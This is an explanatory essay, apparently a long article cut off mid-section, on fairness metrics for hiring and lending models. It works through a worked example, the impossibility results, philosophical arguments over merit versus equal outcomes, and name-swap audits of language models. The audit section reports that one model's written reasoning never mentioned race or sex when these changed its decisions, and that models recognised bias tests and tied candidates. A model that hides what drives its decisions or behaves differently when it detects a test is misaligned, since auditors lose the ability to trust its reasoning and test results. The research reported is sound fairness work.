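# Equal outcomes or equal opportunity as the target of AI fairness metrics, and what Fredman's four dimensions add

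## Disparate impact, fairness metrics and two ideas of equality

Research on algorithmic fairness draws on computer science, law and philosophy to study when decisions based on statistical models treat people fairly. Most of this work compares how groups, such as women and men or Black and white applicants, fare when an employer, bank or welfare office uses a model to assess them. Researchers have proposed many measures for this comparison (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* mentions one list of eleven), and the same system can pass one and fail another. This is partly because of arithmetic and partly because the measures reflect different ideas of equality, which people debated long before computers were used to score job applications.

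AI decision systems are models whose score, ranking or recommendation helps decide who receives a job, loan, benefit, check or service. Often a person still approves the result. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) describes such tools at every stage of hiring, from placing adverts and ranking candidates, through questionnaires, games and recorded video interviews, to the salary offer and the later evaluation of staff. The average job posting draws more than 100 candidates, so a person or a system has to reject most of them early.

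### Scores, thresholds and labels

Suppose the developer of a hiring tool has the files of several thousand past applicants. Each file contains features, such as years of experience or the wording of a CV, and a label, which is the recorded result the model is trained to predict. The label might be a past hiring decision or a manager's performance rating. During training, the model learns which combinations of features go with the positive label. It then gives each new applicant a score, and a higher score means that the positive label is more likely.

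To turn a score into a decision, someone has to set a threshold. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, express this as a rule that gives a positive decision if the score R exceeds some number t. Lowering t selects more of the people who would have done well, but also more who would not. The deployer has to choose t, since training does not set it, and the right value depends on how many places there are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

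In this literature, a "qualified" applicant is one with the positive label. The label does not always match whether the applicant would be good at the job, because labels contain errors, sometimes more for one group than for another. A group's base rate, written p, is the share of its members with the positive label.

The discussion below relies mainly on three proportions. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the qualified whom the tool selects. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the unqualified whom it selects. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of the selected who are qualified. TPR and FPR group people by label, that is, by whether they are qualified, while PPV groups them by the tool's decision. Much of the dispute over metrics is about which grouping to use.

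### Disparate impact

When an employer rejects a woman because she is a woman, US law calls it disparate treatment. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens one group more than another, regardless of intent. European and UK law call this indirect discrimination. The US doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required high school diplomas and test scores. As *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains, the diploma requirement had little to do with job performance and kept a disproportionate number of Black employees from promotion.

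*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) applied this idea to algorithms. In their view, it makes no practical difference whether a program uses an applicant's race or other attributes that have the same effect. Deleting the race column therefore does little to prevent disparate impact. Hiring data contain many proxies for protected attributes. Fabris and colleagues mention voice timbre, which can reveal gender, and names and spoken languages, which can reveal a migration background.

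An employer can defend a practice that produces a disparity as a business necessity, so a disparity alone does not establish a violation. This is one reason Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object to how computer scientists use the term "disparate impact". It now refers to a body of US law, to the finding that a court or regulator makes under that law, and to a ratio in fairness software. To reach a finding, a court has to decide which population is the right comparison, weigh a statistical test, and hear the employer's justification, none of which is part of calculating the ratio.

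The ratio comes from the four-fifths rule in the 1978 US guidelines on employee selection. Under this rule, federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). A smaller gap may also count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. The rule's legal standing is now in doubt because the Justice Department has issued an opinion that the guidelines are unconstitutional, and a proposal to withdraw them has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Auditors still widely use the rule as a rough guide. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), a paper on auditing the software that employers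 use to sort applications, takes 0.80 as its pass mark.

### Formal and substantive equality

Formal equality is the principle that an institution should treat people alike if they are alike in the relevant respects, whatever their group. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a handbook chapter on the philosophy of the subject, illustrates it with an automated system for speeding fines. Every driver over the limit pays the same fine, including politicians and a driver rushing to see a sick relative in hospital. Whether the fine is fair to that last driver depends on whether the reason for speeding is relevant. The principle doesn't specify which respects are relevant, so someone has to decide that separately. Machine learning makes it easy to choose badly, because a model trained on correlations can make almost any attribute look relevant.

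Substantive equality is a family of views that judge equality by people's actual situation, including past disadvantage, and not only by whether they are treated alike. Its proponents hold that applying one rule evenly to people who start from very different places can keep them there. Substantive equality need not mean identical results for everyone. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) describes it as removing obstacles that keep people from taking part in institutions, and gives examples a deployer could act on: accessible interfaces, descriptions in several languages, human counselling and cheaper appeals. These cost money, so someone must also decide who gets the extra help. Proponents disagree about what else substantive equality includes. The legal scholar Sandra Fredman, who gives it four dimensions, holds that neither equal outcomes nor equal opportunity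 is enough.

Equality of outcome between groups is the aim that they receive a good at similar rates. Someone can want women and men to get engineering jobs at similar rates without thinking that every applicant should get one, or that all engineers should earn the same. Some people who hold this aim regard a gap in results as wrong in itself. Others see the gap as evidence of an earlier wrong, for example in schools or in the job advert, and a good explanation of it would satisfy them.

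Equality of opportunity requires that people compete from a fair start and that the selector then judges them on merit. A firm can meet the second requirement without the first if it judges strictly on merit among applicants whose schooling was very unequal. Someone who cares only about the second requirement is close to formal equality, while someone who takes the first seriously may ask for more social change than a defender of equal outcomes does. The distinction between opportunity and outcome therefore does not exactly match the distinction between formal and substantive equality, although people often talk as if it did.

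### The metrics on one hiring example

A hypothetical screener assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 500 applicants are labelled "qualified", compared with 300 in group B. In both groups, the screener selects 80% of the applicants labelled qualified and 10% of the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labelled qualified (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
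| Qualified and selected | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified and selected | 50 | 70 |
| Selected in total | 450 | 310 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 31% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 88.9% | 77.4% |

In the formulas below, P(selected | A) is the share of group A that the screener selects, and P(selected | qualified, A) is the share of A's qualified members that it selects.

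Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, whatever the labels:

P(selected | A) = P(selected | B)

Here the rates are 45% and 31%, so the screener fails this metric by 14 percentage points. The metric expresses equality of outcome more directly than any other in use.

The four-fifths ratio compares the same two rates by division:

P(selected | B) / P(selected | A) ≥ 0.8

The screener scores 31/45 = 0.69 and fails. To pass, it would have to select 360 people from B instead of 310. The ratio of two selection rates can give a different impression from the difference between them. If a firm takes 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is one percentage point but the ratio is 0.5. Fabris and colleagues warn that differences hide large disparities when few people are selected. Watkins and colleagues point out that the ratio also changes if one counts rejections instead of selections.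 The screener rejects 55% of A and 69% of B, and 55/69 is just under 0.80, so the same decisions look much less unequal.

The ratio also does not account for sample size. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the gap between 45% and 31% is more than six standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If the screener had seen 20 people from each group and selected 9 and 6, the ratio would be about as low (0.67), but the gap would be less than one standard error. Statistical tests distinguish these cases, and courts give them more weight than the four-fifths rule.

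Equal true positive rates is a condition on the qualified only:

P(selected | qualified, A) = P(selected | qualified, B)

Equalised odds adds the matching condition on everyone else:

P(selected | unqualified, A) = P(selected | unqualified, B)

The screener meets both, at 80% and 10%. Hardt and colleagues proposed these two metrics because they had two objections to demographic parity. A firm can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each, and it rules out a perfect predictor. In the example, a flawless screener would select 500 from A and 300 from B, a ratio of 0.60, and would fail the four-fifths rule by more than the flawed one does. Whether that counts against the metric depends on how much one trusts the labels and what one thinks of a world with base rates of 50% and 30%.

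Predictive parity starts from the people selected:

P(qualified | selected, A) = P(qualified | selected, B)

The screener fails this metric, at 88.9% for A applicants and 77.4% for B applicants. The practical worry behind the metric is that a hiring manager who notices that recommendations are less reliable for B applicants than for A applicants may begin to discount the screener's recommendations of B applicants.

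*The Fairness Field Guide* sorts most group metrics into three classes that follow this layout. Independence covers metrics that ignore the label, separation covers those that hold the label fixed, and sufficiency covers those that hold the decision or score fixed. An auditor can also calculate some of these metrics sooner than others. An employer knows immediately whom it selected, but it learns how they perform only much later, and it may never learn how the people it rejected would have performed. Fabris and colleagues imagine a recruitment company that drops every label-based measure for this reason and settles on the selection ratio. Outcome metrics may therefore be popular partly because the data they need is available, but that does not show that outcomes are the right thing to equalise.

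Hardt and colleagues called equal true positive rates "equal opportunity", and the name has stuck; the 2026 auditing paper reports the gap as the "equal opportunity difference". The name can mislead, because the metric is much narrower than the moral idea. It compares only people already labelled qualified, so it covers at most the second half of equality of opportunity, judging on merit, and not whether the start was fair. In the example, the metric is fully satisfied even though 500 people in one group and 300 in the other count as qualified, and someone who believes in fair starts would first want to know why those numbers differ. The metric also assumes that the labels are correct. If managers underrate good workers from B, those workers drop out of the comparison, and the true positive rates can still be equal.

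Hardt and colleagues acknowledge part of this limit. They call their criteria "oblivious" because the criteria depend only on the joint statistics of group, label and decision, and they prove that no oblivious test can distinguish between certain situations that people would judge differently on fairness.

### Why one system cannot satisfy them all

The screener selects 80% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in both groups, yet it fails predictive parity. This results from the makeup of the groups, not from careless design. Group B has more unqualified people and fewer qualified people, so a smaller share of those selected from it are qualified.

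Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the relation into one equation. In a group of N people, the screener selects TPR × p × N who are qualified and FPR × (1 − p) × N who are not. The second number divided by the first is the ratio of wrong selections to right ones, which is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for FPR gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

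For group A, p/(1 − p) is 1 and (1 − PPV)/PPV is 50/400 = 0.125. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives 0.10. For group B, the two terms are 0.3/0.7 = 0.429 and 70/240 = 0.292, and multiplying them by 0.8 also gives 0.10.

If p differs between the groups while PPV and TPR are the same, the right-hand side of the equation differs, so FPR must differ too. If the firm improves its screening of B until PPV reaches 88.9% there as well, with TPR still at 80%, it can select only 30 unqualified B applicants instead of 70, a false positive rate of 4.3%. Unqualified people from A are then selected at more than twice the rate of unqualified people from B. The total selected from B also falls to 270, and the four-fifths ratio drops from 0.69 to 0.60. The equation allows one exception, a screener that never selects an unqualified person, because FPR is then 0 and PPV is 1 in both groups, whatever the base rates.

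Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for a simpler reason. A group with base rate p has a selection rate of p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If equalised odds holds, TPR and FPR are equal across groups, so the gap in selection rates is the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR), here 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or the screener selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless.

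Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool that US courts use in bail and sentencing decisions. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. (Unlike in hiring, a positive prediction here harms the person.) Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups, which is predictive parity. In Chouldechova's Florida data on 6,150 defendants, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With base rates that far apart, a tool that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates of some kind.

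The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that both sides could claim to be treating like cases alike. ProPublica counted people as alike if they later behaved the same way, while the company counted them as alike if they had the same score. Formal equality cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which cases are alike.

A second result applies to scores before anyone sets a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The first, calibration within groups, means that a score can be read as a probability in each group, so about 70% of the people who score 0.7 turn out positive. The second, balance for the positive class, means that the truly positive members of both groups have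 the same average score. The third, balance for the negative class, means the same for the truly negative members.

The example's base rates are enough to show why. Let x be the average score of the unqualified and y the average score of the qualified, and suppose both balance conditions hold, so that x and y are the same in A and B. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate, so p = (1 − p)x + py, or p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x. For group A, with p = 0.5, this gives 1 − y = x. For group B, with p = 0.3, it gives 0.3(1 − y) = 0.7x. Both equations hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means that every unqualified applicant scores 0 and every qualified one scores 1. That is perfect prediction. (It does not rescue demographic parity, as the flawless screener showed.)

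How much this matters in practice is less settled. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But the theorem doesn't give a practical threshold for "nearly". *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real-world datasets in which researchers allowed small disparities and found many models that nearly satisfied several supposedly incompatible metrics at once.

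The hiring example has some of this slack. Suppose a stricter threshold for group B selects 225 of its qualified applicants and 42 of the rest. TPR is then 75%, FPR 6% and PPV 84.3%, each within five points of group A's figure, so an auditor with a five-point tolerance would pass the screener on both equalised odds and predictive parity. But the firm would select 267 people from B and 450 from A, a ratio of 0.59. The conflict between those two metrics can therefore be fairly mild while their joint conflict with equal selection rates gets worse, and this second conflict divides equal outcomes from judgement on merit.

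Equal treatment and equal outcomes can also conflict where no algorithm is involved. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), a paper on the economics of equity, gives the example of a treatment that cures some groups more often than others. If doctors treat all groups at the same rate, health will be unequal, so making it equal requires treating groups at different rates. The paper traces the formal point to Dominitz's 2003 analysis of police searching cars for drugs, well before the debate over COMPAS.

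*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) draws the usual lesson that practitioners have to choose among trade-offs according to the setting. That lesson is correct but limited, because it takes the base rates as given, as the proofs do. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops this assumption and lets people respond to the classifier, so the base rates depend on how it makes decisions. In the example, a fairly modest shift in base rates would change one of the verdicts. With the same 80% and 10% rates, the screener would pass the four-fifths rule if at least 372 of group B's 1,000 applicants had the label, instead of 300.

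## The case for equal opportunity and judgement on merit

Defenders of merit hold that an employer owes each applicant a judgement on that applicant's own qualities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023), by Thomas Mulligan, himself a defender of the idea, collects the main arguments. One, from David Miller, is that the best-qualified candidate has a complaint of her own if an employer passes her over, because the employer has kept her from earning rewards that match what she could have contributed. Her complaint stands even if many other women got jobs that year.

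George Sher bases the case for merit on respect. He argues that an employer who hires on ability looks only at traits that make applicants the persons they are, such as their skills, and so treats all of them, including those it rejects, as people whose efforts can make a difference. Quotas conflict with this respect. An applicant's chances depend on the other applicants in any competition, but under a quota they also depend on which of the others share her race or sex. This is what people mean when they say that quotas subordinate the individual to the group. Demographic parity has a similar effect, since the score she has to beat depends on how the rest of her group scored.

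The case for merit does not rest on efficiency. Mulligan imagines a widget factory full of racists, where Daryl is more skilled than John but would make fewer widgets per hour because his colleagues dislike his race. A utilitarian might hire John, but a defender of merit would hire Daryl, because Daryl's merit does not depend on how others react to him. A defender of merit should therefore be wary of a model trained on output records, because it would rank John first.

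On this view, unequal results do not in themselves show that anything went wrong. People differ in natural traits and in their choices about study, careers and how much to work, so fair competition leads them to different jobs and incomes. Meritocrats can acknowledge racial injustice, but they say the remedy is a fairer start, through good public schools and heavy taxes on inheritance. Mulligan argues that a society run this way would be rather egalitarian by present standards. Meritocrats can also accept special efforts to attract applicants from under-represented groups, and even a preference for a group that selectors unconsciously underrate, if the preference only cancels the error. Researchers still dispute how common such errors are.

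The best-known objection comes from John Rawls, who argued that nobody deserves the rewards of talent, because talent comes from luck in genes or upbringing. This is a serious problem for anyone who says that justice means giving people what they deserve, but less of one for Sher's argument, since an employer can respect people's abilities without supposing that they earned them. Mulligan also cites research from several fields in which people of different races, classes and cultures find merit-based distribution fair. This research is evidence of the idea's appeal and a reason to expect resistance to systems that ignore it, but it doesn't prove that the idea is right.

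### Blindness, careers open to talents and fair opportunity

People who agree that opportunity should be equal often disagree about which obstacles are acceptable. Elford's *Equality of Opportunity* orders the possible views by how many obstacles they rule out.

Blindness only forbids the selector to use race, sex or another protected attribute. In machine learning, it usually means deleting that column from the data. "Careers open to talents" adds that the selector must choose whoever is best qualified. An employer who picks CVs by typeface is blind to race but is not hiring on merit. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) treats the two as one idea, called formal equality of opportunity. The distinction matters for algorithms, however, because a group label sometimes improves a prediction. If a test understates the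 ability of one group, a selector who knows each applicant's group can judge merit more accurately than a blind one.

Rawls's fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their social background. Rawls said little about how to apply it, but Mulligan (2023), in *Notes to Meritocracy*, reports that most interpreters read it as a call to cancel out social advantage. Heidari and colleagues give an example of hiring that can ignore sex and select on merit but still fail this standard. Suppose prejudice in schools keeps many women out of higher education, and a hiring algorithm that ignores sex requires every applicant to have a degree. If the job really needs a degree, the algorithm also picks the best qualified applicants, but a talented woman still has worse prospects than an equally talented man.

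People disagree about who should correct unfair starts in life. Elford imagines a university admissions committee in which some members want to choose the best-qualified candidates and others want to allow for the disadvantages that left some candidates less qualified. One can also hold that selecting the best qualified is appropriate only when everyone had a fair chance to become qualified. On that view, accuracy alone cannot justify a hiring model, though it can for someone who thinks schools and taxes should deal with unfair starts.

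### Equalising true positive rates after training

The metric proposed by Hardt and colleagues, equal true positive rates, lets a lender or employer check the merit part of equal opportunity. Their method equalises these rates by changing only the decision thresholds, without altering the trained model.

The method requires past cases with a score, a group and a known outcome. For each group, the developer calculates the true and false positive rates at every possible threshold, which together form the ROC curve. The developer then picks a target true positive rate, using a simple numerical search to find the one that leads to the fewest wrong decisions, and reads off the threshold that produces it for each group. After that, the system needs only an applicant's score and group.

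Equal opportunity often requires a different threshold for each group. Suppose a hiring tool with a threshold of 60 selects 400 of group A's 500 qualified applicants (80%) but only 210 of group B's 300 (70%). Lowering B's threshold to 55 selects another 30 qualified people and raises B's rate to 80%. An applicant who scores 57 is now selected if they belong to group B and rejected if they belong to group A. Blindness forbids this, and discrimination law limits it. The principle of careers open to talents might allow it, depending on how well the score measures each group. If B applicants with 57 are as likely to be qualified as A applicants with 60, the lower threshold corrects a faulty score. But the firm is preferring one of two equally promising people because of group membership if a 57 means the same in both groups.

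Equalised odds is harder to reach, because one threshold per group rarely matches both error rates across groups. The method then sets two thresholds for a group and chooses between them at random for each person. Two people of the same race with the same score can therefore get different decisions, which is an odd result for a metric rooted in judgement on merit.

Hardt and colleagues tested these rules on the 2003 credit scores of 301,536 Asian, white, Hispanic and Black borrowers in the US. They counted a borrower as defaulting if the person fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. They assumed that a lender breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of not defaulting, which means that lending to a defaulter costs about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would not default.

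| Lending rule | Thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | One for each race | 100% |
| Race-blind | One for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | One for each race | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Two for each race, with a lottery between them | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One for each race | 69.8% |

Under the race-blind rule, Black borrowers who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Demographic parity reversed this pattern. Equal true positive rates cost the lender 7.2% of its maximum profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost. Equalised odds cost more than twice as much as equal true positive rates, because the lender has to judge everyone as inaccurately as it judges the group whose scores are least informative. The order of the rules is more useful than the exact figures, because the researchers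 chose a label with a high default rate partly to make the differences visible, whereas the chance of default on a single new loan was only about 2%.

In the second row of the table, a lender free to choose the most profitable threshold for each race earned only 0.7% more than one that used a single threshold. The scores were therefore a fairly accurate guide to repayment, at least for groups large enough to affect profit. Equalising true positive rates went well beyond correcting errors in the scores, and in effect required the lender to accept riskier applicants from some groups.

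Hardt and colleagues defend equal opportunity by considering who should bear the losses from uncertain predictions. When a score is uninformative about a small group, a lender that wants only profit has little reason to improve it, and some creditworthy borrowers in that group are refused loans. If true positive rates must be equal across groups, the lender loses money when it predicts poorly, so it has a reason to collect better data. The argument is strongest where better data exist and only the lender can get them.

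They also describe two situations in which the same adjustment has opposite meanings. In the first, the most accurate score uses race itself to predict repayment, and the adjustment removes the influence of race. In the second, repayment depends only on wealth, which differs between the races, and the score measures only wealth. The adjustment then takes points from the richer group and gives points to the poorer one, which they compare to affirmative action. A defender of merit would welcome the adjustment in the first case and probably reject it in the second. But the statistics on race, score and repayment are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what causes what.

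### Metrics derived from theories of opportunity

Heidari and colleagues work from philosophy to metrics. They borrow a model from economics that divides the influences on a person's life into circumstances, for which nobody should hold the person responsible, and "effort", which covers everything that can justify inequality, including talent. They define a person's advantage as u = a − d, where a is what the person gets from a decision and d is what the person should get based on effort alone.

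Their Rawlsian condition is that among people with the same d, u must have the same distribution in every group. Let a be 1 for a selected person and 0 otherwise, and let d be the label, 1 for a qualified person and 0 for an unqualified one. Since u = a − d, a qualified person has u = 0 if selected and −1 if not, so the condition requires equal true positive rates across groups. An unqualified person has u = 1 if selected and 0 if not, so it also requires equal false positive rates. Together, these two requirements are equalised odds. If d is instead the same for everybody, the condition reduces to demographic parity.

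The luck-egalitarian condition, which follows the economist John Roemer, measures effort by a person's rank within their own group. Suppose there are two women, Alice and Anna, with five and three years of education, and two men, Bob and Ben, with five and seven. The Rawlsian condition gives Alice the same prospects as Bob. The luck-egalitarian condition gives her the same prospects as Ben, because each ranks first within their own sex. It may also place Bob below Alice, even though they have the same education. Its supporters say the lower average among women is itself a circumstance. For Miller or Sher, Bob has the kind of complaint that judgement on merit should prevent.

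| Metric | What a person ought to get (d) | What a person gets (a) | Account of opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Equalised odds | The label | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Predictive parity | The prediction | The label | Luck-egalitarian |

Predictive parity fits this scheme only when people are responsible for what the model predicts about them and benefit from the actual outcome. Heidari and colleagues' example is an online course in which a model predicts whether a student will pass an oral exam. The prediction depends on how the student has studied, and a student who fails must wait a year to try again. Hiring is different because the applicant's benefit is the job itself. Equal predictive value may still matter to the employer, but this derivation gives the applicant little reason to ask for it.

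The scheme also changes how to read the proofs that the metrics conflict. If equalised odds and predictive parity rest on different beliefs about what people are responsible for, and only one is plausible in a given setting, then no one needs to satisfy both metrics there. This works when the choice between the beliefs is obvious, but Heidari and colleagues leave that choice to stakeholders and experts and expect reasonable people to disagree about it.

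Calling equalised odds "Rawlsian" also overstates what the metric does. Rawls compared people of equal native talent and ambition, which no hiring dataset records. Equalised odds instead compares people with the same label, which already reflects schooling, contacts and past discrimination. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge this, and advise using equalised odds only after checking that people with the same label are equally deserving.

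### Name-swap tests of language models

Blindness is the easiest version of equal opportunity to test. The auditor copies a CV, changes only the name, and checks whether the decision changes. Economists first used this test on employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago in which CVs with typically white names got 50% more callbacks, and a later one at 108 large US firms that found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points.

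*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) applied the method to three embedding models, which turn texts into numbers so that their similarity can be measured. The researchers put names on 554 CVs, compared the CVs with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and treated the closest 10% as selected. White names came out ahead in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names came out ahead in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names came out ahead of Black men's in all 27 comparisons. But to mirror the US population, the study used white names that were about 5.5 times as common in ordinary text as the Black men's names. When the researchers used equally common names, Black names came out ahead in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. Some of the apparent racial preference may therefore have been a preference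 for familiar words, although a real applicant with a rare name is disadvantaged either way.

Since 2024, chat models that answer yes or no have mostly favoured Black and female candidates. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles each, matched to real US job adverts. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Ten of the 12 later models tested on gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. The researchers suspect that developers overcorrected when they trained out the old bias, but they did not test this. They regard bias in either direction as a failure of equal treatment, and a consistent defender of merit must do the same.

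The gaps grow when the task looks more like real hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open ones, always with an instruction not to discriminate. The instruction worked when the prompt contained little else. When they added a company's name, location and culture description, or told the model to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing the diversity language from the company description made little difference. In 63 cases where the candidate's apparent race or sex changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, its written reasoning never mentioned either. Editing the model's internal representation of race and gender worked better than instructions and kept the gaps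 below 2.5%, but deployers need access to the model's internals to do this.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports a similar failure of instructions in a Japanese corporate setting, where five models scored women higher even when told to ignore name and gender.

In the newest large audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting between Black and white names was 0.2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. The prompts were minimal, without the company details that brought out the gaps in Karvonen and Marks's study, so these results don't show that developers have fixed the problem.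 The models also recognised the openly comparative tests. When shown one CV under four names, they tied the candidates every time, and when asked what the request was for, they usually described a test of bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran found that candidates gained a slight advantage from being first on the list, about as large as any demographic difference. A system with this bias can ignore race and sex entirely and still violate the principle of careers open to talents, because a candidate's place on a list is not a qualification.

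Averages can hide other failures. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compared 400 first names in ten groups and found little or no average bias when the models had a clear job description, but it warns that this doesn't mean the models are neutral. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included CVs with no name at all. One model rated a weak CV lower when it had a Black, Hispanic or white name than when it had no name, and a comparison between the three groups could easily miss this. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) studied nearly a million CV summaries by four models. When the name changed, the facts stayed largely the same but the praise and criticism shifted, mostly in extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, this made decisions unstable in both directions, so the gains and losses could cancel out in an ordinary audit.

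### Criteria that disadvantage a group when applied identically

Even a perfect name-swap test leaves out a whole class of disadvantage. Write s(x) for the chance that a screener selects a CV with contents x, and suppose that changing the name never changes s(x). The gap in selection rates between groups A and B is then

Σ s(x) × [P(x | A) − P(x | B)]

where the sum runs over all possible CVs. A name-swap test checks whether s depends on the name. The terms in the square brackets, which describe how CVs differ between the groups, never enter the test, because the auditor gives both groups the same CVs.

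Suppose a screener rejects everyone with a career break of more than a year and selects half of the rest. If 5% of men and 30% of women have had such a break, it selects 47.5% of men and 35% of women, a ratio of 0.74. Swapping the name on any CV changes no decision, so a name-swap audit measures a gap of zero. Elford gives the similar example of a criterion that marks down applicants who may need extended leave. Wording can also have this effect. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women's CVs more often contained words like "cared" and "volunteered" and men's words like "repaired" and "competed", and these differences were associated with different hiring results.

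An auditor can swap other details. Karvonen and Marks replaced Georgetown and Emory with the historically Black Howard University and Morehouse College, and found that the models favoured Howard and Morehouse. But this method covers only the details that the auditor thinks of, and it works only if the two versions are equally good qualifications. A career break, for example, is not obviously equal to an unbroken record. Someone who believes in careers open to talents has to find out whether people who took breaks do the job any worse, and someone who follows Rawls will also ask why so many more women than men had to take them.

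## The case for equal outcomes

In 2020 the pandemic stopped students in England from sitting their A-level exams, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to estimate their grades. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), use this case to show that a system can work as designed and still treat people unfairly. The algorithm fitted each school's grades to the results of its earlier students, so a strong student at a school with weak past results could get a lower grade than she deserved. Grades went up at small private schools and down at larger state schools, which have historically taught more Black, Asian and minority ethnic students. After a public outcry, students got the grades their teachers had predicted.

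The change removed the cap on strong students but not the causes of some schools' weak results, such as unequal access to good teaching and tutoring. Wachter and colleagues call the cap a technical bias, because the system added it. They call the older inequality a social bias, which perfectly accurate data would still contain. More data can reduce technical bias, but it only records social bias in more detail.

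The case for equal outcomes starts from social bias. If managers have underrated Black staff, or poor students could not afford unpaid internships, the records used to train a hiring model will reflect this. An auditor who treats those records as the truth will approve a model that repeats the pattern. The employer then follows the model's recommendations, and the resulting hires become training data for the next model. Defenders of equal outcomes conclude that the auditor should look at who gets the jobs.

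The earlier hiring example shows how much an audit based on labels can miss. The screener selects 80% of the applicants labelled qualified and 10% of the rest. Suppose group A's labels are right, but group B has 500 capable applicants, of whom 300 are labelled qualified and 200 are labelled unqualified because of biased ratings. The screener selects 240 of the 300. If it treats the 200 like other applicants labelled unqualified, it selects 20 of them. It therefore selects 260 of B's 500 capable applicants, or 52%, compared with 80% in A. The audit still reports a true positive rate of 80% for both groups.

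### Two assumptions about the data

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the quality decision-makers care about from the evidence they have for it. A university may want determined students but have only their answers to a questionnaire, and an employer may want someone who knows the job but see only years of experience. Nobody can observe the quality directly, so anyone who calls a decision fair has to assume something about how the evidence relates to that quality.

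One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the evidence reflects, with little distortion, the quality it is meant to measure. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups are nearly alike in that quality, so a large gap in the evidence comes from how people measured the quality. Friedler and colleagues cite research which found that verbal questions on the SAT, a US university admissions test, worked differently for African American students.

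*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) states both assumptions as formulas. Let Y be the recorded label, Y′ the true quality and Z the person's group. "What you see is what you get" then means

Y′ = Y

and "we're all equal" means that Y′ is independent of Z, so that

P(Y′ = 1 | A) = P(Y′ = 1 | B)

If Y′ = Y, the people labelled qualified are the qualified ones, so comparing error rates among them makes sense. This supports equal true positive rates and equalised odds. Under the same assumption, Friedler and colleagues prove a related result about individuals: a rule that treats people with similar records similarly also treats people of similar ability similarly. They do not discuss either of the two metrics.

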